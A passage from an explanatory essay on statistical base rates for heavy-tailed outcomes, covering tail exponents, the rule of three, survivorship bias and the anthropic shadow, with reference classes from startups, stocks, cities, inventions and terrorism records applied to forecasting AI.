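### Why averages settle slowly

Estimating the expected loss by averaging past losses also takes many cases when the tail is heavy. With thin tails, the error of an average of n losses shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many cases. When α is between 1 and 2, the variance is infinite and the error shrinks only in proportion to 1/n^(1 − 1/α). Halving it then takes 8 times as many cases if α is 1.5 and about 400 times as many if α is 1.13.

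Taleb and colleagues attach an α of about 1.13 to the "80/20" rule, under which a fifth of the cases account for four fifths of the total. They cite a calculation that the sample average of such a quantity needs about 10^14 observations to gain as much reliability as the average of 30 draws from a bell curve. That figure seems too high. If reliability means the average absolute error relative to that of a single observation, the rate in the previous paragraph gives a few million. The practical conclusion is the same, because no reference class of companies, wars or accidents has a few million independent members above a high threshold.

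The sample average is also more likely to be too low than too high. With an α of 1.13, the true mean is 8.7 times the threshold, and about 41% of it comes from cases more than a thousand times the threshold. Only 1 case in about 2,500 is that large, so a sample of 100 has a 96% chance of containing none. The expected average of a sample without one is 5.2 times the threshold, and most such samples average less. The rare samples that contain one have averages far above 8.7 times the threshold, so the estimates are right on average even though nearly all of them are too low.

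Lognormal distributions can have the same problem as power laws. Taleb and colleagues describe one in which 85% of observations fall below the mean and half fall below 13% of it. An insurer with a few years of data on such losses would probably set premiums too low, and its record would look excellent until the first very large claim.

Taleb and colleagues prefer to estimate α and derive other quantities from it, because estimates of α converge much faster than sample averages. The true mean is α/(α − 1) times the threshold, so a mean calculated from α accounts for losses larger than any on record. This removes much of the downward bias, but the formula is very sensitive when α is close to 1. If α is estimated at 1.13 from 400 cases, moving it one standard error up or down gives means of 6.4 and 14.6 times the threshold. With the same estimate from 100 cases, one standard error down puts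 α at about 1.02, and the mean could be more than 50 times the threshold.

### When the event has never happened

For the outcomes that worry people most, the record may contain no cases at all. A clean record still limits how likely the event can be. Suppose that N independent trials, each with the same chance p of the event, have all passed without it. The probability of such a record is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

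p = 3/N

because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. This is the rule of three. If p were higher than 3/N, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance. Sixty years without an accident of a certain kind therefore suggest an annual chance of no more than about 5%. The rule gives an upper limit, not a best estimate, and a chance of one in a million would fit the same record even better.

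Laplace's rule of succession gives a single estimate. After s events in N trials, the chance of an event in the next trial is

(s + 1)/(N + 2)

which is 1/(N + 2) when s is zero. Because the rule treats every value of p as equally likely at the outset, N trials without an event have a chance of 1/(N + 1), and N + 1 such trials have a chance of 1/(N + 2). Dividing the second by the first gives (N + 1)/(N + 2), the chance that a clean record continues for one more trial. The event therefore has the remaining chance of 1/(N + 2). After sixty clean years, this is 1.6% for the next year, about a third of the limit from the rule of three.

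The chance of at least one event in the next m trials is m/(N + m + 1). After sixty years without an event, the chance of one in the next sixty is about 50%. Compounding 1.6% a year would give 62%. This is higher because compounding keeps the rate fixed, even though each further year without an event would be evidence of a lower p.

The starting assumption matters most when the record is short. With no trials, Laplace's rule gives a chance of one half, which is far too high for most kinds of catastrophe. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice, puts more weight on values of p near 0 and 1 and gives 1/(2N + 2) after N clean trials. After four clean years, Laplace's rule gives 17%, the Jeffreys prior gives 10%, and the exact version of the rule of three gives an upper bound of 53%. Anyone who cites four clean years as proof that a technology is safe, or the 17% as proof that it is dangerous,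 is relying mostly on the starting assumption.

Smaller events can narrow the range. Suppose 200 accidents have passed some threshold and none has exceeded a hundred times that threshold. The rule of three puts an upper limit of 1.5% on the chance that the next accident above the threshold will be that large, and Laplace's rule estimates the chance at 0.5%. If the sizes of the 200 accidents give an α of 1.5, the power law gives 0.1%, with a range of 0.06% to 0.16% for one standard error either way. The extra precision comes entirely from assuming that the same power law holds for accidents much larger than those on record. The rule of three makes no assumption about sizes, so a cautious planner might still consider its limit.

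### Cases that are not independent

All these formulas use the number of independent cases, which can be much smaller than the number of rows in a data set. This is common when periods overlap. Sixty years of records contain 51 ten-year periods if a new one starts every year, but neighbouring periods share nine of their ten years, and at most six fit without overlapping. If the event has never happened, applying the rule of three to 51 periods gives an upper limit of about 6% on its chance in a decade. The exact limit with six periods is 39%, the same as the ten-year limit calculated from the sixty separate years.

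Cases from the same period can also depend on one another, as companies do when they share a boom. For yes-or-no outcomes in which every pair of cases has the same correlation ρ, the effective number of cases for estimating a frequency is

N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred companies carry as much information as about nine independent ones. A million would carry only about as much as ten, because the effective number cannot exceed one divided by the correlation. Adding companies from the same boom therefore soon stops helping, and the forecaster needs companies from other periods.

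Dependence can also make tests of the tail's shape unreliable. Gerlach and Altmann (2019), in *Testing statistical laws in complex systems*, simulated a sequence of values that followed a power law overall, with each value depending on the one before. The procedure of Clauset and colleagues wrongly rejected the power law far more often than the intended 5% of the time, because the dependent values fluctuated more than independent ones and the test counted the extra fluctuation as evidence against the power law. Dependence also made the estimates of α less accurate than the standard formulas imply.

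To correct for dependence between observations, Gerlach and Altmann measure how far apart two values must be in the sequence to be effectively independent, and divide the sample size by that distance. They then run the usual tests on random subsamples of the reduced size. In their simulation, the distance was 407 values, which reduced 100,000 observations to an effective sample of 245 and brought the rate of false rejections back to 5%.

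Gerlach and Altmann applied the same method to 59,555 earthquakes in Southern California between 1981 and 2010. Because large earthquakes set off others, two events had to be 791 earthquakes apart, or about five months, to be roughly independent, which reduced the effective sample to about 75. The test firmly rejected the Gutenberg–Richter law, under which the energy of earthquakes follows a power law, with the full sample but not with the smaller one. They caution that failing to reject a law does not confirm it, and 75 cases would seldom be enough to detect a moderate departure. The relative error of the estimated exponent also rises, from about 0.4% for 59,555 independent cases to about 12% for 75.

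## Startups, stocks, cities and inventions as reference classes

Forecasters can't reliably estimate a tail exponent from AI companies, which are too few and too young, so they have to use one from older reference classes. Startups, stocks, cities and inventions are among the best documented.

One way to compare these classes is to ask how likely each is to produce a member ten times larger than any so far. Suppose a class follows a power law and then doubles in number, with new members that are independent and come from the same distribution. Dividing every new member's size by ten leaves a sample with the same tail but only 10^(−α) times as many members above any given large size. The chance that one of these shrunken members still beats the old record is their share of the combined group:

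10^(−α) / [1 + 10^(−α)]

The number of members drops out, so only the exponent matters.

| Reference class | Tail exponent α | Chance that a doubled class contains a member at least ten times the old record |
|---|---|---|
| Profitable early investments in startups, to 2019 | 1.3 | 1 in 21 |
| Wealth created by American listed firms, 1926 to 2025 | about 1 | 1 in 11 |
| The 1,000 largest American cities and towns, 2000 | 1.4 | 1 in 26 |
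| Financial returns to patented inventions | 0.6 to 1 | 1 in 5 to 1 in 11 |
| Citations to patents | 3 to 5 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

These chances assume that the power law continues without limit, which is more plausible for some of the classes than for others.

### Startups

Othman (2020), in *What AngelList Data Says About Power-Law Returns In Venture Capital*, analysed 1,808 investments made through AngelList, an online platform where investors buy shares in young companies. Each investment was made before the company's Series C, the third main round of venture funding, and was at least a year old by June 2019. In each case, the company had changed in value or the investors had already sold. Among the investments that made money, the return multiples followed a power law with a density exponent of about 2.3, so the tail exponent α is about 1.3. This means that about 1 in 20 of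 the investments that exceed a given multiple also exceed ten times that multiple. Mistaking the 2.3 for α would lower that estimate to 1 in 200.

A lognormal fit the smaller multiples but underpredicted those above about ten times the investment. The best investment had returned more than a hundred times its cost, which Othman considers virtually impossible under the lognormal. But this comparison relies on a plot instead of a likelihood ratio test, and some of the multiples are paper values based on a company's latest funding round.

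According to *On Power Laws*, a newsletter article, most of a venture fund's gains come from about one investment in 25, while nearly two thirds of investments lose money. The article also reports that in 2012 Airbnb and Dropbox made up about three quarters of the value of all the companies that the startup programme Y Combinator had invested in. Such records tend to miss failed companies, so the true share of investments that lose money may be higher.

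Small samples are therefore a poor guide to the average. Othman simulated investors who each picked ten of the 1,808 investments at random. Before fees, an equal stake in all 1,808 beat 66% of these investors. A forecaster who used ten random startups to estimate the average return would likewise guess too low about two times out of three.

The AngelList tail may also be too thin for older companies. One percent of the profitable investments returned at least 22 times their cost. If the tail continues from there with an α of 1.3, a profitable investment has a 1 in 40,000 chance of returning 2,200 times its cost, which is the return Othman gives for Peter Thiel's early stake in Facebook. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) reports that 1,001 American companies first received venture capital in 2010. At that rate, a return like Thiel's should occur about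 once in forty years, even if every company made money. Yet Uber's earliest investors, who invested only six years after Thiel, made roughly 5,000 times their money, according to Koh and Othman's *How Portfolio Size Affects Early-Stage Venture Returns*. Part of the gap exists because many startups raise money from individuals and never appear in the venture capital count.

Age probably explains more of it. In the Kauffman Fellows interview *Venture Returns with Abe Othman of AngelList*, Othman says that a company tends to grow about as much in its third and fourth years combined as in its first year alone. So early investments catch the fastest growth and also have longer to compound. Returns on the earliest investments come to follow a power law with an infinite mean only with time. The formula α = 1/(mT) also gives a heavier tail for a longer horizon T, but it assumes that growth rates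 persist, and the tail gets heavier more gradually if growth slows. A sample that includes one-year-old investments should therefore have a higher α than the same investments will have a decade later.

An AI startup could conceivably return a multiple ten times Uber's. A stake bought at a $20 million valuation would return 50,000 times its cost if the company reached $1 trillion and issued no new shares. An investor who buys into an established AI company at $100 billion could not conceivably do as well, because even matching Thiel's multiple would require a value of $220 trillion, about twice the world's annual output. The startup base rate thus applies to AI companies at the stage Kerr and colleagues describe, when the odds of success are low, extremely skewed and unknowable until someone invests.

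### Stocks

*One Hundred Years in the U.S. Stock Markets* (Bessembinder, 2026) covers 29,754 common stocks, issued by 29,081 firms, between 1926 and 2025. It measures how much each firm's shareholders gained beyond what they would have earned from one-month Treasury bills, which totals $91 trillion across all firms. About 59% of firms reduced their shareholders' wealth by this measure, and another 37% created only enough to offset those losses. The remaining 1,082 firms account for the whole net gain, and 46 of them account for half of it. The median stock lost about 7% over its life, while the average stock gained more than 30,000%.

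These figures do not include a fitted exponent, but they allow a rough estimate of α. Powell, a financial journalist, reports from the same paper that the top 8 firms created a quarter of the net wealth and the top 208 created three quarters. Each further quarter of the total takes about five times as many firms, going from 8 to 46 (a factor of 5.8), then to 208 (4.5) and then to 1,082 (5.2). If α were exactly 1, the kth largest firm would be about 1/k times as large as the first, and multiplying the number of firms by a fixed factor would add a fixed amount to the total. The exponent is therefore close to 1 from the ninth firm down.

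The very largest firms created less wealth than this pattern implies. If the pattern held all the way to the top, the largest firm would have created about $14 trillion, but Apple, the largest, created $5.02 trillion. A true power law would produce a top firm that small or smaller about 6% of the time, so the shortfall suggests, but doesn't prove, that the tail falls faster at the top. A firm ten times larger than Apple would have created $50 trillion, more than half of the net wealth the whole market created in a century.

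The record has nevertheless risen quickly. Up to 2016, Exxon Mobil led with about $1.2 trillion, or 2.89% of $42.6 trillion. Nine years later, Apple's total was four times as large, before adjusting for inflation. Apple had been on the stock market since 1980. The calculation in the table counts only new members, so it misses records set by older members that keep growing.

Concentration has also increased. Half of the net wealth created up to 2016 came from 89 firms, compared with 46 for the full century. Between 2017 and 2025, 13 firms created half of the $48.4 trillion added. A forecaster who used the 1926–2016 record as a base rate would have expected these gains to be spread more widely. Bessembinder leaves open whether AI will strengthen the tendency for a few winners to take all or let more specialised firms thrive. Wealth creation is also highly concentrated globally. W. P. Carey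 School of Business' *Do stocks outperform Treasury bills* describes a study of 64,000 global stocks, in which 2.4% of firms accounted for all the net wealth created between 1991 and 2020.

The stocks with the highest percentage returns built them up slowly. Altria, a tobacco company, holds the record with a return of 16.5% a year for a hundred years, which turned $1 into $4.4 million. Vulcan Materials, which sells sand and gravel, returned 14.0% a year over the same period, turning $1 into about $500,000. The top 30 stocks spent an average of 94 years on the market. An AI company that owed its size to a few years of very fast growth, much of it before listing, would have a different history. To match these stocks' returns, it would need to stay profitable for decades and keep the profits from going to rivals or customers.

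### Cities

Economists have long disagreed about the shape of the tail for cities. Zipf's law holds that the number of cities above a given size is inversely proportional to that size, which means an α of 1. In *Zipf's Law for Cities*, Gabaix plotted log rank against log population for the 135 largest US metropolitan areas in 1991. The slope gave an exponent of 1.005 with a stated error of 0.010, but Gabaix notes that simulations put the true error at around 0.1.

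The random growth that Gabaix uses to explain the law takes time to produce a power law. In simulations, the exponent came close to 1 once the cumulative variance of growth reached about 0.7. With the variance of 0.2 a decade that Gabaix cites for American cities, this would take 35 years. French and Japanese cities, with about 0.013 a decade, would need more than 500 years. By the same arithmetic, firms whose annual growth had a standard deviation of 50% would need about three years, so even a young industry could already have a power law tail.

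In 2004 the economist Jan Eeckhout reported that a lognormal distribution describes the populations of all 25,359 places in the 2000 American census, from villages to New York. Levy (2009), in *Gibrat's Law for (All) Cities*, objected that the largest 0.6% of places, which hold more than 23% of the population, follow a power law instead, with an estimated α of about 1.35.

Eeckhout (2009), in a reply with the same title, argued that a curve fitted only to the largest 150 places will always match them better than one that also has to match the other 25,000, and that an analyst can choose the cut-off that favours a power law. Eeckhout also argued that plots with logarithmic axes exaggerate small discrepancies among the largest cities. Eeckhout's own test allowed the predicted rank of any city to be wrong by up to 142 places, and the largest cities were within that margin.

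The second argument also exposes a weakness in Eeckhout's test, which lets the largest city rank anywhere down to 143rd and so provides almost no evidence about the extremes. Eeckhout's lognormal has a median of about 1,450 people and a standard deviation of 1.75 for the logarithm of size. It gives only a 1 in 90 chance that any of the 25,359 places would be as large as New York, which had 8 million people in 2000. Levy's power law gives about an even chance. For a city ten times larger than New York, the chance is about 1 in 180,000 under the lognormal and 1 in 30 under the power law.

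Malevergne, Pisarenko and Sornette (2009), in *Gibrat's law for cities*, settled much of the dispute with a test that distinguishes a power law from a lognormal above any chosen threshold. The 1,000 or so largest places, which hold more than half of the population, fit a power law with an α of 1.4 ± 0.1, and a lognormal describes the smaller places better. Malevergne and colleagues also rejected Zipf's exponent of 1 for any group much larger than the top twenty. They give Eeckhout's standard deviation as 1.25 instead of 1.75, which makes the lognormal look easier to rule out than it is. Their main test does not depend on this number, because it compares the power law with lognormals of any standard deviation.

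The units also differ. Gabaix counted metropolitan areas, which combine a city with its suburbs, while the census places follow legal boundaries. A forecaster similarly has to decide whether to count an AI company together with its parent firm.

A power law that fits most of a reference class well may still underestimate its largest member. Igoshin, Makarov and Morozov (2026), in *Universal power law and condensation of wealth or population*, studied the 40 largest urban centres in each of 53 countries. The pooled data, excluding each country's largest city, had an α of 1.10. They used the gaps between the remaining cities to calculate how large the largest should be. If the largest cities followed the same power law as the rest, about half would exceed this figure. 36 of the 53 did, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. Paris was 4.2 times as large as expected and Bangkok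 17.2 times, while São Paulo was slightly smaller.

Their model offers a possible explanation. Cities exchange people one at a time, and the larger city is more likely to gain. Most cities settle into a power law with an α of 1, but this distribution can hold only a limited number of people. Once the total population exceeds that limit, nearly all the excess collects in one city.

AI companies would resemble Gabaix's cities if large and small companies grew at the same average rate. If having more users helped a company win users from its rivals, the exchange model would fit better, and the leader could be far larger than the sizes of the others suggest. Total population limits the size of a city, and the number of potential customers limits the size of an AI company. A city ten times larger than New York would have held 28% of the American population in 2000.

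### Inventions

*Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes* (Scherer and Harhoff, 2000) compares eight data sets on inventions and innovations by firms and universities. The top 10% of each set captured between 48% and 93% of its total returns. If each set followed a power law throughout, these shares would correspond to an α of about 1.47 and 1.03, respectively. Scherer and Harhoff conclude that even a large portfolio of research projects keeps much of its risk, because its total return depends on whether it includes one of the few great successes.

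Silverberg and Verspagen (2007), in *The size distribution of innovations revisited*, applied extreme value statistics to patent citation counts and to monetary data. The monetary data were owners' estimates of what their patents were worth in the Netherlands and Britain, and Harvard University's income from licences. Most of each distribution looked lognormal, but the tails were heavier than lognormal. The tail exponent was between 3 and 5 for citations and between about 0.6 and 1 for the monetary data.

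The choice of measure therefore matters more here than the choice between a power law and a lognormal. An invention that breaks the record for citations has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of beating it tenfold, while one that breaks the record for earnings has a 1 in 10 to 1 in 4 chance. A forecaster who judged the potential of AI research from citation counts would expect far too few extreme commercial successes.

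A single AI technique with an identifiable owner could belong to the reference class of inventions, but AI as a whole could not, because it combines many inventions and much of its value goes to people who do not own them. AI as a whole is more comparable to technologies such as electricity and the steam engine. A list of those would probably contain fewer than the 20 or so cases that Belzile and Davison recommend for fitting a tail, and historians would disagree about which to include.

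### Technology adoption

The share of people who use a technology cannot exceed 100%, so successful technologies differ mainly in how quickly they spread. Forecasters often describe adoption with a logistic curve, in which the ratio of users to non-users grows by a constant percentage each year. If a product goes from 1% of the population to 10% in a year, that ratio rises elevenfold. Two more years at the same pace would take the product to 55% and then 93%. A forecaster who instead multiplied the share by ten each year would reach 100% after one more year and 1,000% after two.

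*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and newer technologies spread faster than older ones. The 45-year average is therefore probably too long as a base rate for a new technology, and a forecaster should give more weight to recent cases.

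Generative AI has spread faster overall than the personal computer or the internet did. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) reports a national survey in which 39% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using it in August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release. The internet had reached about 20% after two years and the personal computer about 20% after three. At work, however, generative AI had spread only about as fast as the personal computer.

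*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users by July 2025, about 10% of the world's adults. That share can grow only about tenfold before it includes every adult. The number of messages and the amount users spend have no such ceiling, because each user can send more and spend more.

The comparison with older technologies also depends on the start date. Bick and colleagues count from the first mass-market product, which for generative AI means November 2022. Comin and Hobijn count from the invention, which for AI could mean the 1950s, and by that measure AI was adopted slowly. ChatGPT also reached people who already had phones and internet connections, whereas electricity required new power stations and wiring. ChatGPT's early growth is a fair guide to other AI products that need only a phone or a computer. For uses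 that require new machinery or a reorganised workplace, electricity's slower adoption is the better reference class.

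## Survivorship and other selection in the historical record

Startup databases list companies that received funding, and histories of technology cover inventions that people remembered. If a case's outcome affects its chance of being recorded, the frequency of success in the record will differ from the true frequency. The best-known example is survivorship bias, where the data include only cases that lasted or succeeded. It usually makes success look too common, but its effect on the tail exponent α is harder to predict.

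### Correcting venture capital returns

Investors learn what a private company is worth only when it is sold, lists on the stock market or raises more money. These events are more likely after the company has done well. In *The risk and return of venture capital*, Cochrane (2005) studied about 16,600 funding rounds between 1987 and June 2000, and could calculate the return from investment to sale or listing for only about 22% of them. Nearly half of the rounds were in companies that were still private.

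Cochrane explains the correction with an extreme case in which every company goes public as soon as its value has grown tenfold. Every recorded return is then tenfold, whatever the true distribution. But the share of companies that have listed by each age still provides a point on that distribution. If 10% list within a year, for example, the top 10% of one-year returns must start at tenfold.

The full method replaces the tenfold rule with a gradual one. Every three months, a company's value changes by a random factor drawn from a lognormal distribution. A sale or listing becomes more likely as the value rises, and companies that have lost most of their value may close. The rest continue to the next quarter. Cochrane looks for the growth rate, spread and exit rule that make the actual records most probable, including those of companies with no measured return.

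Before the correction, the average return was 698%, and the average log return (the natural logarithm of final value divided by initial value) was 108%. After it, the annual averages were 59% and 15%, respectively. This comparison exaggerates the bias because the uncorrected figures cover the whole time from investment to exit. If a typical exit took three years, a log return of 108% would be 36% a year, still more than twice the corrected figure. In the corrected model, the median investment grows by about 16% a year, and a few very large gains raise the average to 59%.

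Cochrane also describes a warning sign that forecasters can look for in other data. Log returns normally add up over time, so the average five-year return should be about five times the average one-year return. In the venture data, the average return at exit hardly rose after the second year, because the winners kept leaving the sample.

The size of the correction depends on the model. An earlier working paper version of *The Risk and Return of Venture Capital* put the corrected log return at about 7% instead of 15%. Korteweg and Sorensen (2011), in *Risk and Return Characteristics of Venture Capital-Backed Entrepreneurial Companies*, used data up to 2005 and let the chance of seeing a new valuation depend on the time since the last funding round. Their correction reduced the companies' estimated monthly return, beyond what exposure to the stock market would explain, from between 5.2% and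 7.9% to about 3.4%.

The choice of years mattered even more. Korteweg and Sorensen's corrected excess return was 1.6% a month in the period up to 1993, 5.8% in the late 1990s and −2.7% between 2001 and 2005. Maréchal, Burguet and Mermoud, who also correct for selection in *The New Risk and Return of Venture Capital* (2023), estimate an expected return of about 38% a year for 2010 to 2022. A forecaster who removed all survivorship bias from the records of one boom would still have a poor base rate for other periods.

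Only 9% of the rounds in Cochrane's data were in companies recorded as out of business. But according to *TechRank* (2022), Ewens corrected for selection in a 2009 study and found that 60% of venture investments lose money. A count of closures would therefore miss most of the losing investments.

### What missing failures do to the tail

Cochrane assumes a lognormal distribution, so his corrected estimates provide no evidence about whether the tail follows a power law. Missing failures do not always distort estimates of the tail. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 startups reach revenues of $10 million, and revenues above this threshold follow a power law with an α of 1.5. A database that leaves out 8,000 startups that closed before reaching the threshold would still give the same estimate of α, because that estimate uses only revenues above the threshold.

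| | All 10,000 startups | The 2,000 in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Share that pass $10 million | 10% | 50% |
| Share that pass $100 million | 0.32% | 1.6% |
| Chance that a company above $10 million also passes $100 million | 1 in 32 | 1 in 32 |
| Tail exponent α | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The missing failures make the estimated base rate of success five times too high but don't change the estimate of α, because the Hill estimator uses only cases above the threshold. Likewise, Othman could estimate α for profitable AngelList investments without a complete list of the unprofitable ones. To estimate the chance that a new investment will return more than ten times its cost, a forecaster also needs to know how many investments lost money.

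Estimating the tail exponent α from cases above a threshold works only if each of those cases is equally likely to be in the data. A database that lost half of them at random would give the same α on average, with a larger error. Cochrane makes the same point about average returns, which are unbiased if the chance of seeing a return does not depend on the company's value.

Large cases are often better recorded than small ones. If the chance that a case of size x is in the data is proportional to x^b, the sizes in the data follow a power law with an exponent of α − b instead of α. For example, if the chance doubles with every tenfold increase in size, b is about 0.3, and a true α of 1.5 would be estimated as about 1.2. The forecaster would then overestimate the chance of exceeding a hundred times the threshold by a factor of about four. This could happen with accidents if newspapers ignored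 most of the small ones, or with companies if large ones survived recessions better and the database included only companies that still exist.

Selection can also make the estimate of α too high. If rivals tend to buy the most successful startups, for example, a list of independent companies will be missing many of its largest members.

### Lists of technologies drawn up afterwards

*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) gives an example of how the order of selection matters. A researcher finds ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet and notes that none of them has died of a heart attack. This is little or no evidence for the diet, because the researcher looked for people who had already lived that long. If the researcher had picked ten people at random when they were young, and all of them had reached 100, that would be good evidence.

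Historians' lists of transformative technologies include the steam engine and electricity because those changed the world, and leave out inventions that seemed just as promising but came to little. A forecaster can use such a list to study how transformative technologies spread, but not to estimate how often a promising technology becomes transformative. If a list has 20 entries and 180 equally promising technologies failed, the base rate is 10%. To estimate the base rate, a forecaster would have to collect the technologies that experts considered promising at some past date and find out what became of each. This would be laborious, and the failures would be the hardest to find.

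Estimates of how long technologies take are biased too. Suppose engineers started work on 100 technologies 40 years ago, each with a constant yearly chance of success and an average wait of 40 years. By now about 63 will have succeeded, after an average of only 17 years. A forecaster who averaged only the successful technologies' waits would expect the next technology far too soon. Dividing all the years of waiting, including those spent on the 37 unfinished technologies, by the 63 successes gives the correct average of 40 years.

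*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) shows that the same problem affects forecasters' scores. One question on the forecasting site Metaculus asked whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. They captured it in 2021, which settled the question. Had they not, the question would have stayed open until the deadline and would not have counted toward anyone's score before then. Questions that close early therefore tend to be those where the event happened, which makes forecasters look as if they had underestimated its chances.

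Lehmann examined 2,018 Metaculus questions that had closed by August 2024. Only 35 had deadlines after that month, but including them raised the frequency of events, for a given forecast, by about 1.5 percentage points. Scoring only questions whose deadlines have passed avoids this bias. Someone who counts the AI milestones that arrived ahead of schedule and ignores those still pending will conclude that forecasters were too cautious, even if their probabilities were right.

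### Catastrophes that leave no observers

Nobody can find a catastrophe in their own past that would have prevented them from existing. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that the historical record therefore leads people to underestimate the risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and nearby exploding stars.

Let P be the chance that a catastrophe occurs in some period and Q the chance that humanity survives it. For people who exist at the end of the period, the probability that the catastrophe occurred is

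PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Ćirković and colleagues divide P by this probability to get an "overconfidence parameter":

η = (1 − P + PQ) / Q

If a catastrophe has a probability P of 0.5 and humanity has a probability Q of 0.1 of surviving it, survivors have a 1 in 11 chance of finding one in their past. The true probability is then 5.5 times the frequency survivors would observe (η = 5.5), and this ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history provides no reliable estimate of the risk of events that would certainly kill everyone. If so, the rule of three could not put an upper bound on the risk of extinction.

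Ćirković and colleagues do not apply the argument to every risk. Astronomers estimate the chance of a collision with a black hole from what they know about the galaxy, so the estimate does not depend on the Earth's survival. For human-made risks, in which Ćirković and colleagues include AI, the distant past contains little relevant data anyway.

Thomas replies that survival is evidence of a low P, and that this cancels the supposed bias. The table shows the effect for a planet where Q is 0.1 and the geological record contains one supervolcanic eruption in eleven periods. It compares a P of 1/2 with a P of 1/11, the rate in the record.

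| Evidence | Probability if P is 1/2 | Probability if P is 1/11 | Hypothesis favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survives all eleven periods | 1 in 718 | 39% | the lower P, by 281 to 1 |
| One eruption, given that life survived | 39% | 10% | the higher P, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Survival and one eruption together | 1 in 1,862 | 3.9% | the lower P, by 72 to 1 |

Someone with the same eruption record from a planet where eruptions are harmless would also favour the lower P by 72 to 1. The reason is visible in the formula. The probability of k eruptions in n periods, all of them survived, is

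[n! / (k!(n − k)!)] · P^k · (1 − P)^(n − k) · Q^k

Q^k is the same for every value of P, so it drops out when the forecaster compares those values. Ćirković and colleagues use a formula of this form for a series of disasters. With their starting assumptions, it leads to Laplace's rule of succession, as it would if the disasters posed no danger to the observers. Their η correctly describes how rare catastrophes would look to survivors who already knew P, but it is not a method for estimating P from the record.

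An earlier online essay, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, makes a similar argument about a planet whose sky is more likely to be blue when the risk is low. If its inhabitants correct their historical record for the fact that the sky is blue, they must also treat the blue sky as evidence of low risk, and they end up with the same estimate as if they had ignored the sky.

Defenders of the anthropic shadow can object that people were bound to find that they had survived, so their survival cannot count as evidence. Thomas answers by imagining an observer on Mars, whose existence does not depend on eruptions on Earth. The Martian can clearly treat life's survival on Earth as evidence. A person on Earth knows the same facts about the eruptions, so Thomas argues that the two should reach the same estimate.

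This answer depends on how people should reason from their own existence, which philosophers still dispute. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, describe two rival rules. One favours hypotheses that make the reasoner's existence more likely, but it tends to favour theories in which the universe is very heavily populated. The other treats the reasoner as a random draw from a class of observers, but its results can depend on the class chosen. Brewer and colleagues propose combining the two, and argue that the choice of class does not affect the main conclusions if the class is large enough.

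The anthropic shadow can return under the random-draw rule if the same unknown P applies to a vast number of planets and the class contains only observers who actually exist. Some planets will have survivors whatever P is, so survival no longer favours a low P, and only the 3.9 to 1 in favour of the higher P remains. Thomas argues that ordinary reasoning about chance should not depend on how many people the outcome allows to exist. That seems right for practical forecasting, since otherwise an insurer on Earth and one on Mars would charge different premiums for the same volcano.

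Correcting for the shadow may not change the estimate much. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom consider events that would destroy whole regions of space. If these were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed late. According to Thomas, this method implies that such events are on average at least 2.5 billion years apart, at 95% confidence. Using survival alone as evidence gives 4.5 billion years.

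The dispute matters even less for AI because the record is short. Even if survival counts fully as evidence, ten years without AI causing human extinction would rule out only a yearly extinction risk above about 26%.

### Choosing the case to forecast

Selection can also affect the case a forecaster wants to predict. People tend to look up a base rate when a company is growing unusually fast, and part of that growth is usually luck.

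Suppose that companies' lasting growth rates average 10% a year with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, that luck in any one year has a standard deviation of 40 points, and that both follow bell curves. Luck then accounts for 80% of the variance in one-year growth. A company that grew by 110% last year beat the average by 100 points, of which 80 are probably luck, so the best estimate of its lasting growth rate is 30%.

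Heavy tails can change this result greatly. If lasting growth rates have a heavy tail and luck does not, an extreme year probably reflects an extreme lasting growth rate, and the forecaster should reduce the estimate much less. If luck has the heavier tail, the forecaster should reduce it more. The forecaster can tell which case applies from the later growth of many fast-growing companies, but not from one year of data on one company.

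The number of companies the forecaster looked at also matters. Among 1,000 companies with identical lasting growth rates and the same amount of luck as in the example, the fastest in any year would beat the average by about 130 points through luck alone. Commentators who pick out the fastest-growing AI company are making this kind of selection, even if they never list the others.

The forecaster should choose the reference class by the same rule that selected the case. If a company attracted attention because its revenue tripled in a year, the class is every past company of similar size whose revenue did the same, including those that later collapsed. Using the base rate for all companies would usually make the forecast too low, and extrapolating the company's recent growth would usually make it too high. Because every company in the class grew this fast, the company's growth is not a reason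 to expect it to outperform the class.

A venture fund's decision to invest in a startup may be weak evidence that the startup will be an extreme success. *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?* (Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen, 2026) compared real venture portfolios with random ones matched on timing, location, sector and number of companies. The real portfolios were no more likely to contain very high returns. If a forecaster already knows a startup's sector, location and funding date, learning that a venture fund chose it over similar startups should therefore raise their estimate of its chance of extreme success little, if at all.

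## Records of terrorism, war, pandemics and cyber losses

Researchers have fitted heavy-tailed distributions to records of terrorist attacks, wars, pandemics and cyber incidents to estimate the chance of events as large as the worst on record, or much larger. The further an estimate goes beyond the largest recorded event, the more it depends on assumptions that cannot be tested against the data.

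### The chance of an attack like 9/11

The RAND-MIPT terrorism database covers 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007. The deadliest, the 11 September 2001 attack in New York, killed 2,749 people. The next deadliest, a coordinated truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, in 2007, killed about 500. Clauset and Woodard asked whether 9/11 was a freak event or one that the record of smaller attacks made reasonably likely.

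They removed 9/11 from the data so that it could not influence the answer, and then used the bootstrap, repeating three steps 10,000 times:

1. Draw a new sample of attacks from the database.
2. Fit a tail to the attacks above a threshold.
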